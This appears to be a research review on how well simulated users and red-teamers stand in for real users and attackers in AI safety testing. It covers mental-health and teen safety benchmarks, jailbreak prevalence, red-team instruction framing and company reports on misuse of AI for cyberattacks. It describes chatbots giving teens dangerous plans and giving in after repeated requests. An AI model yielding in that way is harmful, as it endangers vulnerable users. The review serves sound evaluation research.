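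Some of the error at the extremes is probably due to chance. Even with a perfect simulator, a task with a true success rate of 30.8% would fail five times in a row about 16% of the time, and the team would then have placed it among the hardest. Chance can't easily explain the gap on the moderate tasks, though with three tasks at each level, one odd task could account for much of it. One group of people also doesn't perfectly predict the results of another. Zhou and colleagues, who grouped tasks differently and used another agent, found a calibration error of 8.1 points between groups of people.

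The agent did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, even after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The participants who spoke African American Vernacular English were all Black and those who spoke Standard American English were all White, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Whatever the cause, the simulation didn't reveal the gap, and reweighting can't fix that because none of the simulated customers spoke African American Vernacular English.

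Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. The team read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers and decided who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the customer in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones. They blamed the agent in 24.5% of the conversations with people and 48.9% of the simulated ones. Even where the two failure rates agree, a developer who worked only from the simulated conversations would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on how it handles misunderstandings.

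### Asking for medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied medical decisions, where a misunderstanding could be fatal. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each person had to name the medical conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home.

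The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the person. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no new symptoms. The simulated patients held 300 conversations, ten for each combination of scenario and model.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
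| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

Adding a simulated patient accounted for about half of the drop in naming conditions, but none of the drop in choosing care. The simulation was therefore more realistic than an exam, at least for naming conditions, but still much too optimistic.

Simulation was worse at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. For the level of care, each extra point in simulation went with an extra 0.20 to 0.33 points among people, depending on the model; perfect prediction would have given one point. For naming conditions, there was no detectable relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios. One reason for the poor prediction is that in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong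 about the level of care, whereas people given the same scenario varied.

People sometimes gave the models incomplete information, and they did not always use what the models told them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all human conversations, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers.

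Small omissions could be dangerous. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were caused by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient who always mentioned the sudden onset would not have revealed the bad advice.

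The models in this study date from 2024. A newer model might prompt users to say whether the pain came on suddenly, which would narrow the gap between people who volunteer that detail and people who don't. Researchers can't measure that improvement with simulated patients who offer everything at once.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

Bad advice usually does harm only if someone acts on it. In *Rel-A.I.* (2025), Kaitlyn Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed 50 people the start of an AI system's answer to a question and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. The questions covered five subjects, and the openings expressed strong, moderate or weak confidence.

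In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the exercise with language models in place of the people. People had relied on 83% to 90% of the strongly worded answers, depending on the subject, and 6% to 15% of the weakly worded ones. The simulated users' rates were often very different. One small model, Qwen 0.5B, never relied on an answer, and another, Phi 3.5 mini, relied on 66% to 93% of the weakly worded ones.

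The most accurate simulated user, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording. Its average error in reproducing how reliance differed between subjects was 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with another 50 people would give an error of about 3.5.

A larger model, Qwen 72B, was off by 30.9 points on average but put the 15 combinations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is weak support for using simulated users to rank conditions, because ranking the combinations only by how confident the wording is, regardless of subject, would score 0.94. The model's ranking therefore reflected little more than people's tendency to trust confident answers.

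All the models were open, had at most 72 billion parameters, and were well behind the best current models, so stronger models may do better. The original study was also small and lacks individual records, which makes its differences between subjects uncertain. Neither problem explains a simulated user that never relies on an answer, or one that relies on most of the answers that begin by admitting doubt.

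### Paid customers and real ones

The people in both τ-bench studies were stand-ins too. Researchers paid them to play a customer, gave them a goal and told them not to invent facts. Nobody was out of pocket if the refund failed. The participants in the medical study had no headache. What a tester wants to know is how simulated users differ from real ones, and that difference has two parts:

real − simulated = (real − paid participant) + (paid participant − simulated)

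The studies above measure only the second part. The first could add to it or partly offset it. A real customer who needs the money might be angrier than someone paid to play a customer, or might prepare better and have the order number ready.

Chen argues that participants with assigned goals can't show whether simulators make decisions as people do, because a person told to buy a flight never really decides against it. Chen instead used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a simulator received the real exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real message and the simulated one.

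The simulator closely matched customers who eventually paid, but was less accurate for those who never did. Customers who never paid expressed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones, and weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages but 40.1% of simulated ones. This supports the idea that simulated users stay interested for too long. It doesn't directly measure how often they fail to leave, because every comparison starts from a point where the real customer did reply.

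A second comparison with real users, *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026), found that a simulator pushed back more often than people did, which complicates the view that simulators are simply too agreeable. The study used 1,777 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In each exchange, the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The simulator, based on the model GPT-6 Luna, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

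Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the chatbot was right, which another model judged. When the chatbot endorsed a false belief, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. For example, one user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

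Other simulators had different faults. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as well as people did, but pushed back after 43% of challenges, twice the human rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back somewhat less often than people. A language model did the labelling, and Huang selected unusually clear challenges, so the exact rates wouldn't apply to ordinary conversations. Still, the differences are a good reason to check each simulator separately before using it in a test that depends on disagreement.

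Both studies of real users compare simulated and real messages one at a time, after a history that a real person wrote. The τ-bench studies compare whole conversations, but their human participants were paid. None of these studies measures how far a simulated user diverges from a real one over 20 turns in which each reply depends on the last.

### From helpfulness to harm

A cooperative, articulate user generally makes an assistant look more helpful. The effect on the harm rate is less predictable, because different harms depend on different user behavior.

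Some harms require a clear request. A model willing to give dangerous instructions will give more usable ones to a user who states the goal precisely and supplies every detail, so simulated users who do this could make the harm look more common than it is. But if the model fails mainly on indirect requests, the same simulated users will make the harm look rarer.

When harm comes from a user's confusion, the direction of the tests' error is clearer. The person with the headache got dangerous advice after leaving out one detail. Tests with simulated users who give complete accounts will tend to miss such failures. The more a failure depends on missing information, the more these tests will understate it.

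A simulated user's persistence can make red-teaming underestimate or overestimate how often real conversations turn harmful. A model may refuse at first and give in after the third request. A simulated user that politely accepts the refusal will miss this failure, while one that argues twice as often as people do may trigger it too often. Staying longer also raises the chance of a harmful reply, even if the user applies no pressure. Suppose each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful. If real users leave after five replies and simulated users stay for 20, about 10% of real conversations and 33% of simulated ones will contain a harmful reply.

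Chatbots can also do harm by agreeing with a user's false belief, and a knowledgeable simulator is poorly suited to testing for this. A real user whose belief the chatbot endorses will usually carry on, and user and chatbot may reinforce each other. A simulated user that starts correcting its own belief pulls the conversation back towards reality, so the test could miss a harm that takes several rounds of agreement to develop.

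A test may count harm only when the user acts on bad advice. In such a test, a simulated user like Phi 3.5 mini would act on far too much of it, while one like Qwen 0.5B would never come to harm.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and having people repeat a smaller set of the tasks to check whether the agents rank the same way. This check is still needed when every model is tested with the same simulator. Suppose one chatbot gives bad advice when users leave things out, and another has safeguards that weaken in long conversations. A simulated user who explains everything and never leaves would make the first look safer than it is and the second look more dangerous, and could easily reverse their ranking.

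## Simulated users in distress and testers posing as teenagers

Researchers can compare a simulated shopper with people paid to play one, but they can't do the same when the simulated user is suicidal, paranoid or 14 years old. They therefore rely on clinicians to write the characters and judge whether they are believable.

### Three designs

Most of the evidence comes from three tests published in 2026, which differ in what they ask the simulated user to do. For SIM-VAIL, an audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, three psychiatrists wrote the instructions for 30 user profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played them all. One profile is a depressed user who has come to see suffering as a sign of depth and invites the chatbot to agree. The instructions usually also state which weakness the test is meant to find, and so indicate to the simulated user what a failure would look like.

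VERA-MH's simulated users act out a profile without any such target, and they may leave if the chatbot stops being useful, unlike the simulated customers who never do. For the current set of 100 profiles, Belli and colleagues drew most characteristics at random and independently within each level of suicide risk. GPT-5.2 then wrote the biographies, and clinicians checked the results. Drawing characteristics independently produces variety, but it doesn't preserve how they occur together in real people. Isolation, money trouble and earlier suicidal thoughts probably often occur together, and chatbots may handle people with all three worst.

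*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots with simulated users aged 13 to 17. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, which has 106 written scenarios. At a chosen point, the program copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reply from the teenager. If the chatbot suggests telling a parent, for example, the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in another. The copies are identical up to that point, so any consistent difference afterwards must come from the teenager's reply. The scenarios branched into 983 versions, and Mock and colleagues ran them with and without a "teen-aware" prompt, producing 32,555 conversations. The prompt was a standing instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first.

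| | SIM-VAIL | VERA-MH | SAFE-Teen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 10 exchanges | 30 turns (20 in the validation study) | 20 exchanges |
| Who judged realism | 27 doctors, from single messages | 5 clinicians, from whole conversations | 4 clinicians, from 10 whole conversations |
| Realism result | 4.15 out of 5 | 3.43 out of 5 for presentation, 2.89 for communication style | "Mostly" or "very realistic" in all 12 ratings of the chosen simulator |
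| Judge model against clinicians | Correlation of 0.49 | Alpha of 0.81 | 91% agreement overall; alpha of 0.66 where a criterion applied |

Alpha, like kappa, discounts agreement by chance.

### What the tests found

In SIM-VAIL, a judge model scored how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the user, but it still came first when GPT-5 took over as both user and judge. Simulated users with mania or psychosis drew the most concerning replies, and scores rose as conversations went on. Scores were lower when a simulated healthy adult pursued the same six aims, so the aims alone did not cause the failures.

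The failures in VERA-MH were mostly omissions. Bentley and colleagues examined 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the judge model gave the worst rating because the chatbot never asked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The judge model found information about suicide methods in only two. In SIM-VAIL, by contrast, chatbots often went along with the user too readily. Two sound tests can find different faults in the same chatbot partly because of how they are designed. SIM-VAIL's users invite agreement, whereas many of VERA-MH's drop hints that the chatbot has to notice.

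Some of VERA-MH's simulated users may have hinted at their suicide risk too faintly. Clinicians' ratings of that risk matched the simulated users' instructions 72% of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches the clinician saw less risk than the instructions specified. When a chatbot fails to respond to a "high-risk" user, then, the user may not have sounded high-risk.

In SAFE-Teen, the overall failure rate across 22 safety criteria was 43.3% without the teen-aware prompt and 24.9% with it. Without the prompt, individual chatbots ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mock and colleagues ran about nine versions of each scenario with the same teenager and counted a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any of them, so these figures are higher than the rate for a single conversation would be.

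Comparisons between versions are more informative. Without the teen-aware prompt, failures rose by 11.8 percentage points on mental-health diagnosis and 9.7 points on medication advice when the teenager used emotional pressure to get around a refusal. When the teenager declined outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt and 1.6 points with it.

Such differences measure what a chatbot does if a teenager pushes back, much as the Beijing actors measured what doctors did if a patient would buy medicine elsewhere. A harm rate also depends on how many teenagers push back. If pushing back raises the failure rate by 12 points, the average rate rises by 3 points when a quarter of teenagers push back and by 9 when three quarters do. SAFE-Teen does not estimate what share of teenagers push back.

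The prompt cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but it helped much less with indirect signs of suicide risk, which chatbots still failed to respond to 52% of the time. For a separate benchmark, the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the models generally handled explicit risk better than less clear cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 again scored highest. The agreement between separately designed tests makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one simulator.

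### How far to trust the scoring

The judge model in VERA-MH agreed most closely with clinicians, but those clinicians had trained on the same scoring form, received feedback between batches and worked for the same company. They also agreed closely with one another, at 0.77. The doctors who scored SIM-VAIL had only an instruction sheet and typically rated 16 exchanges each. Their scores correlated at 0.41 with one another's and 0.49 with the judge model's. Weilnhammer and colleagues correctly conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as another clinician, but that is a low standard given the doctors' limited agreement with one another.

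The 91% agreement in SAFE-Teen is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the decisions were about whether a criterion applied at all, and usually it did not. The judge model and most of the clinicians both rated a reply in only 58 cases, and the alpha for those cases was 0.66. Mock and colleagues report that their clinicians still disagreed after two rounds of calibration, for instance about when asking about risk starts to introduce new worries. Training can help raters apply a scoring guide consistently, but their agreement would not show that the guide identifies the replies that hurt people.

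Spring Health's commercial interest is another reason for care. The company co-led the development of VERA-MH, employed the clinicians who validated it and then used it to score its own product. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the product first scored 76 out of 100. After the company worked on the weaknesses the test had revealed, it scored 82, ahead of general-purpose chatbots. The changes may well have helped real patients, but Belli and colleagues themselves warn that developers could tune a system to the fixed set of profiles. An outside team could check for this by running the product on profiles Spring Health had never seen.

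### What a realism rating measures

The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study judged only whether they could imagine a real person saying each message to a chatbot. They rated 44% of the messages genuine-sounding, 36% broadly plausible, and only 1% clearly artificial. This is good support for using the transcripts to prove that a failure can happen, but much weaker support for a harm rate, because a believable message can still be unusual. If all 30 simulated users wrote fluent, candid messages, the doctors might rate every message genuine-sounding even though many real users write three words at a time.

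VERA-MH's simulated users may write longer messages than real people in distress do. In the current version, their median message was 53 to 63 words long, depending on the chatbot (the lengths are apparently in words), and three quarters of their messages were longer than about 35. The people paid to play customers in the shopping and airline tasks used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages. Someone in distress may well write more than someone returning a purchase, but nobody has checked whether they write this much more.

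The SIM-VAIL doctors also saw only one exchange at a time. Bentley's clinicians read whole conversations, and some said the simulated users' least realistic trait was repetitiveness, which no rater could notice in a single message. This may explain much of the gap between 4.15 and 2.89. Ratings also varied with the model playing the user. For communication style, Gemini 3 averaged 3.21 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 2.52. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reported a more favorable earlier check, in which clinicians who read a small set of conversations generally found the simulated users "highly realistic". The developers have since given the simulated users a memory of what they said, so even the later ratings may no longer apply.

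None of the three teams mixed real conversations with the simulated ones, so the realism ratings have no baseline. SIM-VAIL's 4.15 would be excellent if doctors rated real messages 4.2 on average, but rather poor if they rated them 4.9.

Belli and colleagues concede that there is no agreed standard of realism. Clinicians are likely to compare a simulated user with the patients they know from therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. Clinicians also mainly see people who seek care or are brought to it by others, so they rarely meet those who confide in a chatbot because they can't face a clinician. The raters may not have had much psychiatric experience either. Ten of the 27 doctors in the SIM-VAIL study stated a specialty, and of those, six were family doctors, three were non-specialists and one was an anaesthetist.

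For SAFE-Teen, adults judged whether a language model sounded like a teenager. The four clinicians preferred GPT-5.6 Terra to GPT-5.4 Mini, calling Terra "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and Mini in 4 of 12, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Mock and colleagues acknowledge that no adolescents checked the replies. Teenagers could better judge whether the slang is out of date and whether someone their age would tolerate 20 exchanges.

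### Adults posing as teenagers

The best-known test of this kind used human testers. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, registered ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one each for the themes of mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse. ChatGPT did not verify their ages. The researchers followed a prepared list of prompts and recorded conversations of up to two hours. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that there were 20 prompts for each teenager.

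ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then gave detailed, personalised plans for things like drug use and extreme dieting, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The researchers repeated their questions and classified more than half of the 1,200 responses as dangerous.

This is strong evidence that the failures were possible and easy to reproduce, but poor evidence of how often teenagers receive dangerous answers. Three lists of 20 prompts make 60, so the 1,200 responses would amount to about 20 answers to each. Repeating a prompt shows how much the chatbot's answers vary, but doesn't widen the sample of teenagers. If the 1,200 responses were independent, a figure near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If ChatGPT always answered a given prompt the same way, the margin would be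 about 13 points, as it would be for 60 responses. Both margins also assume that the prompts were a random sample of what teenagers write. But the campaigners, like decoys in online stings, were adults who needed evidence, and they chose the prompts to look for dangerous advice.

Anyone can send the same prewritten prompts to another chatbot or to a later version of the same one. But the tester sends each prompt regardless of how the chatbot answered the last one, whereas a good answer might have led a real 13-year-old to stop, argue or confess something. A fixed list also suits harms that begin with a request, such as dangerous dieting advice, better than harms that a chatbot initiates.

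Open-ended conversation reveals those better. Mock and colleagues cite an investigation by the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, in which adult researchers used accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI, a service where people chat with fictional characters. One character offered a supposed 15-year-old a cannabis edible, and others encouraged the children to hide relationships or medical decisions from their parents. But a tester who improvises can steer the conversation, and no two testers will steer it the same way. SAFE-Teen compromises by using scenarios that fix what the teenager reveals and roughly when, while the simulator chooses words that respond to the chatbot.

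Companies have responded to later tests by pointing to progress. An August 2026 study found that chatbots were getting better at identifying suicide risk. OpenAI called the report encouraging, and a Google director said that Gemini "continues to improve" (Axios, *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). A test can show progress even if its absolute harm rate is wrong, as long as its errors stay the same from year to year. The errors may not stay the same once developers can train on published prompts or profiles.

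### Months of use

None of the three simulated tests follows a user beyond one conversation, and VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh by design. SIM-VAIL and SAFE-Teen reached the models through developer interfaces, so SIM-VAIL's results leave out the memory and extra safety systems that a consumer app may add. When Weilnhammer and colleagues extended the conversations that had stopped early to the full ten exchanges, the average score rose by only 0.23 points. This suggests that stopping early had little effect on the average score, but the extension did not test the effects of repeated conversations.

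A test can mention a long history without reproducing it. In one SAFE-Teen conversation, a 14-year-old tells GPT-5.6 Luna that they have talked every night for about ten months and asks it to say "I love you". Luna declines, then offers the words as pretence, and at the seventh request types them without qualification. The exchange looks like a realistic example of persistence overcoming a refusal, but Luna had only one sentence about those ten months to go on. After 300 real evenings, a chatbot with memory might recognise a pattern of dependence that one without that history would miss. It might also treat every earlier endearment as a precedent. The missing history could therefore make the test too harsh or too lenient.

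Testing for relapse would also take at least two linked conversations. A person might mention suicidal thoughts in March, feel better in April and return in May with a vague remark that is alarming only if you know what they said in March. In the Delhi tuberculosis study, sending the actors back for second and third visits changed the measured failure rate.

Simulated users also don't change their minds as people do. A SIM-VAIL user with psychosis begins by suspecting surveillance and keeps looking for confirmation, as instructed. A real person might arrive with a faint suspicion and leave convinced, or the chatbot might talk them out of it. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested part of this by replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's scores were about 0.4 points lower than in an unaltered copy. But the simulated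 user was still following its original instructions. A real user might have calmed down, which would make the benefit larger, or felt rebuffed and gone elsewhere. All three tests score what the chatbot writes, so they can't show whether anyone came to harm.

Some real uses are hard to foresee. Sarah Schwettmann, one of the researchers on the August study, told Axios about a friend who had Claude write fiction about the friend's own suicide, including how Schwettmann might react. Schwettmann argued that developers should try to anticipate such cases instead of hoping for a perfect model. Simulated users can help with that only after someone has thought of the case.

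### Is the result a "risk floor"?

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe a "risk floor", which is sound as a list of failures because testing more kinds of user can only add to the list. But they also argue that even a modest floor "per conversation" matters when millions of people bring such problems to chatbots. That treats the floor as a rate, and testing more kinds of user can lower a rate, since some of them may trigger no failures.

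In at least 518 of the 810 conversations, or 64%, the chatbot gave a reply that the judge model scored 7 or higher for concerning behaviour. If this were a true lower bound, at least 64% of real conversations with vulnerable people would contain such a reply, which Weilnhammer and colleagues do not claim.

That bound would hold only if simulated users provoked failures no more often than real ones. SIM-VAIL's instructions, such as "Push the AI toward validating your view that nothing will improve", suggest that they provoke failures more often. People in crisis can push hard too, and someone in a manic state may push harder than any simulator, but they don't plan their messages to expose a weakness in the chatbot.

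In one experiment, the team took the user's message just before the first reply that scored 7 or higher and had a model rewrite it to put less pressure on the chatbot, while keeping the character and tone. They then generated new replies to both the original message and the gentler one. The replies to the gentler messages were much less concerning. Because both replies were new, one unlucky reply in the original conversation can't explain the difference. The result supports the team's view that harm depends on what the user says. It also means that if real users press less than the simulated ones, the real harm rate could be well below the rate in the test.

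*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) takes the search for failures much further. A language model played therapy clients, based on 58 profiles, while the models under test played the counsellor. If a conversation produced no failure, a program used the judge's comments to revise the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. Depending on the model, the search succeeded in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases, meaning it produced a failure rated at least 2 on a five-point severity scale. Repetition alone can produce such figures, since five independent attempts with a 40% chance each would succeed at least once 92% of the time. The search is a good way to find weaknesses, which is what Lee and colleagues built it for, but its success rate is closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on the failure rate in real conversations.

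SIM-VAIL could still yield a genuine lower bound with one more piece of information. Let *w* be the share of real conversations in which the user behaves as the simulated users do, and *q* the failure rate in those conversations. Whatever happens in all the others:

real harm rate ≥ *wq*

If *w* were 5% and *q* were 64%, at least 3.2% of real conversations would contain a failure, assuming the consumer app responds as the bare model does. If *w* were 0.1%, the minimum would be 0.064%. The 810 simulated conversations provide an estimate of *q*, but estimating *w* requires conversations from real users.

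## Red-teamers compared with genuine attackers

Some users want to cause harm and may ask an AI system for help with a fraud, a break-in or a weapon. Companies test how the system would respond by having red-teamers try to get the same help. Red-teamers really do try to get it, but they are paid, have permission and follow instructions, so their attempts can go differently from a criminal's.

### Goals, resources and risks

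A red-teamer tries to find any failure that the scoring rule counts, while an attacker wants one result that works. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to write fake news. The model instead wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. This reply would have been useless to someone trying to mislead the public, but one scoring method counts it as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the study reviewed, 14 used that method.

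*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises in which people did the red-teaming and 190 automated methods. The human red-teamers had between 30 minutes and two weeks. Their pay ranged from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of work by security professionals, and some organisers offered prizes. One exercise capped messages at 30 words, and another gave no points for attacks that took too many turns.

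Attackers set their own limits on time and effort, and these probably vary more than red-teamers' limits do. Someone who expects to steal $50,000 may find it worthwhile to spend weeks on the job, while someone acting on a whim may give up at the first refusal. Expertise varies on both sides. Red-teamers range from members of the public to licensed professionals, and attackers from amateurs to state-sponsored groups. A test that uses only security professionals or only crowdworkers represents a small part of that range.

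Red-teamers also have permission, so they risk little by asking for something illegal. An attacker could lose the account or go to prison, and so has a reason to hide what a request is for. If models catch open requests more easily than disguised ones, a red-teamer who asks openly will make them look safer than they are. But organisers often limit what red-teamers may do once an attack succeeds. Under one set of instructions in Feffer's review, red-teamers are barred from destructive actions but asked to document whether those actions would have been feasible. Automated red-teamers, by contrast, are often told that no legal or ethical limits apply, possibly because their own safety training would otherwise make them refuse.

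Red-teamers and attackers also stop at different points. Red-teamers stop when the session or budget runs out, and one common automated method allows 20 queries per attack. Attackers stop when they get a usable answer, lose their account, give up or switch to another system. The number of attempts alone can change the success rate considerably, as it can when simulated users stay longer than real ones.

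### What companies have seen attackers do

The best public information about genuine attackers comes from companies that have caught them. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Analysts matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare for an attack, for example by writing malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

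The least skilled of these attackers used about 16 different techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributes the small gap to AI, which can carry out technical work that unskilled attackers could not do alone. The computer security news site CyberScoop drew a similar conclusion from a later Anthropic report, which includes an operation run by Chinese undergraduates. A red team that simulates amateurs as trying only a few simple techniques may therefore underestimate them. Skill still matters, because the higher-risk attackers concentrated on more demanding stages of an attack and built systems that let the model link those stages with little human help.

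The mix of attackers can also change quickly. Anthropic's scoring system rated 33% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second half. Some of the increase could reflect changes in which accounts Anthropic noticed or chose to study, but a red team modelled on attackers from the first half might have been out of date six months later.

The later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors and propaganda institutions. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers "continuously test our safeguards", which is hard to reproduce in a ten-hour exercise. The company also says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical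 misuse.

Both reports cover only people whom Anthropic caught. The study of 832 accounts also excludes banned accounts whose activities Anthropic did not know in enough detail. An attacker who got what they needed from a few innocent-looking requests may never have attracted attention, and someone who left after one refused request would have given the analysts little to study. The averages of 16 and 20 techniques therefore describe people who used the system heavily enough for Anthropic to detect and study them, and the reports can't show what share of all attackers succeed.

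A much larger collection of conversations gives some idea of what less determined people do. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) searched 2.2 million public chatbot conversations for *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around a model's safety restrictions. Most came from general use, but about 78,000 came from red-teaming events at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

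Creo and colleagues compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on 12 measures, such as length, range of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. They expressed each difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The average difference was 0.016, and the largest, for length, was 0.20. They conclude that users are "stuck" at a level of complexity not much above normal conversation. If so, a red-teamer who writes elaborate attacks is unlike most people who try to get around a chatbot's restrictions.

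That conclusion depends heavily on how the team identified jailbreak attempts. They counted any conversation in which software rated the user's side as toxic, and called it successful if the chatbot's side was toxic too. A user who swore at the chatbot would count as an attacker, while one who politely asked how to make a poison might not. Even at the DEF CON events, most of the conversations the team inspected were general questions or tests of what the system could do, rather than attacks. The measures also describe a request's wording rather than the idea behind it, and a cunning request can be short and plain. The study is reasonable evidence about people who provoke chatbots into saying offensive things, but it provides little evidence about those who want serious help with a crime.

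### How instructions change what a red team finds

Red-teamers work from instructions, whereas genuine attackers choose what to ask for. Across the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some were simply to make the AI behave badly, while others specified one risk and divided it into categories.

To measure how much the instructions matter, the team took five real sets of instructions, written for red-teaming exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the most specific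 added an example involving a particular poison.

The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them by a fixed procedure. The team used them against five target models, making 22,500 attacks in total, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
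| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples of what to try / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail combine different patterns for psychological and physical harm. For psychological harm, adding a specific example raised the success rate from 16.0% to 22.7%. For physical harm, the success rate fell with each added level of detail, from 14.6% to 13.1% and then 12.5%. It fell most for the target GLM-5.2, from 13.9% when the instructions named physical harm in general to 5.1% when they named loss of life. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a harm that models are heavily guarded against triggers refusals. A team with narrow instructions about the worst harms could therefore report a lower success rate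 than one with broad instructions, even for the same model. The broad team's successes might also be less serious, since a reply about a minor injury and one about a killing both count as physical harm.

The largest gap in the table, between instructions with and without examples, is also among the least certain. Only two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples, and only two defined harm. Even with thousands of attacks, the team can't rule out that those sets differed from the others in some more important way. The evidence on kind of harm and level of detail is better because the team varied these systematically within every set.

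Choosing a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, while choosing a different target model changed them by a factor of about 1.31. So when two companies report different success rates, the instructions could account for nearly as much of the gap as the models. The main patterns held when the team used a more advanced model as the attacker and when they used it as the target. But every red-teamer was a language model, and people might read the same instructions differently or ignore them. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants.

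A sponsor's priorities shape the mix of harms in a red-teaming test, which is one reason that mix can differ from the one in real attacks. If the instructions never mention a harm and red-teamers don't find it, that is weak evidence that attackers wouldn't find it either.

### Are the test prompts like real ones?

Kaur measured how closely two standard sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble ordinary user queries, using 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Based on shared words, with unusual words given more weight, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. Using a neural network to compare meanings gave 0.19 and 0.055.

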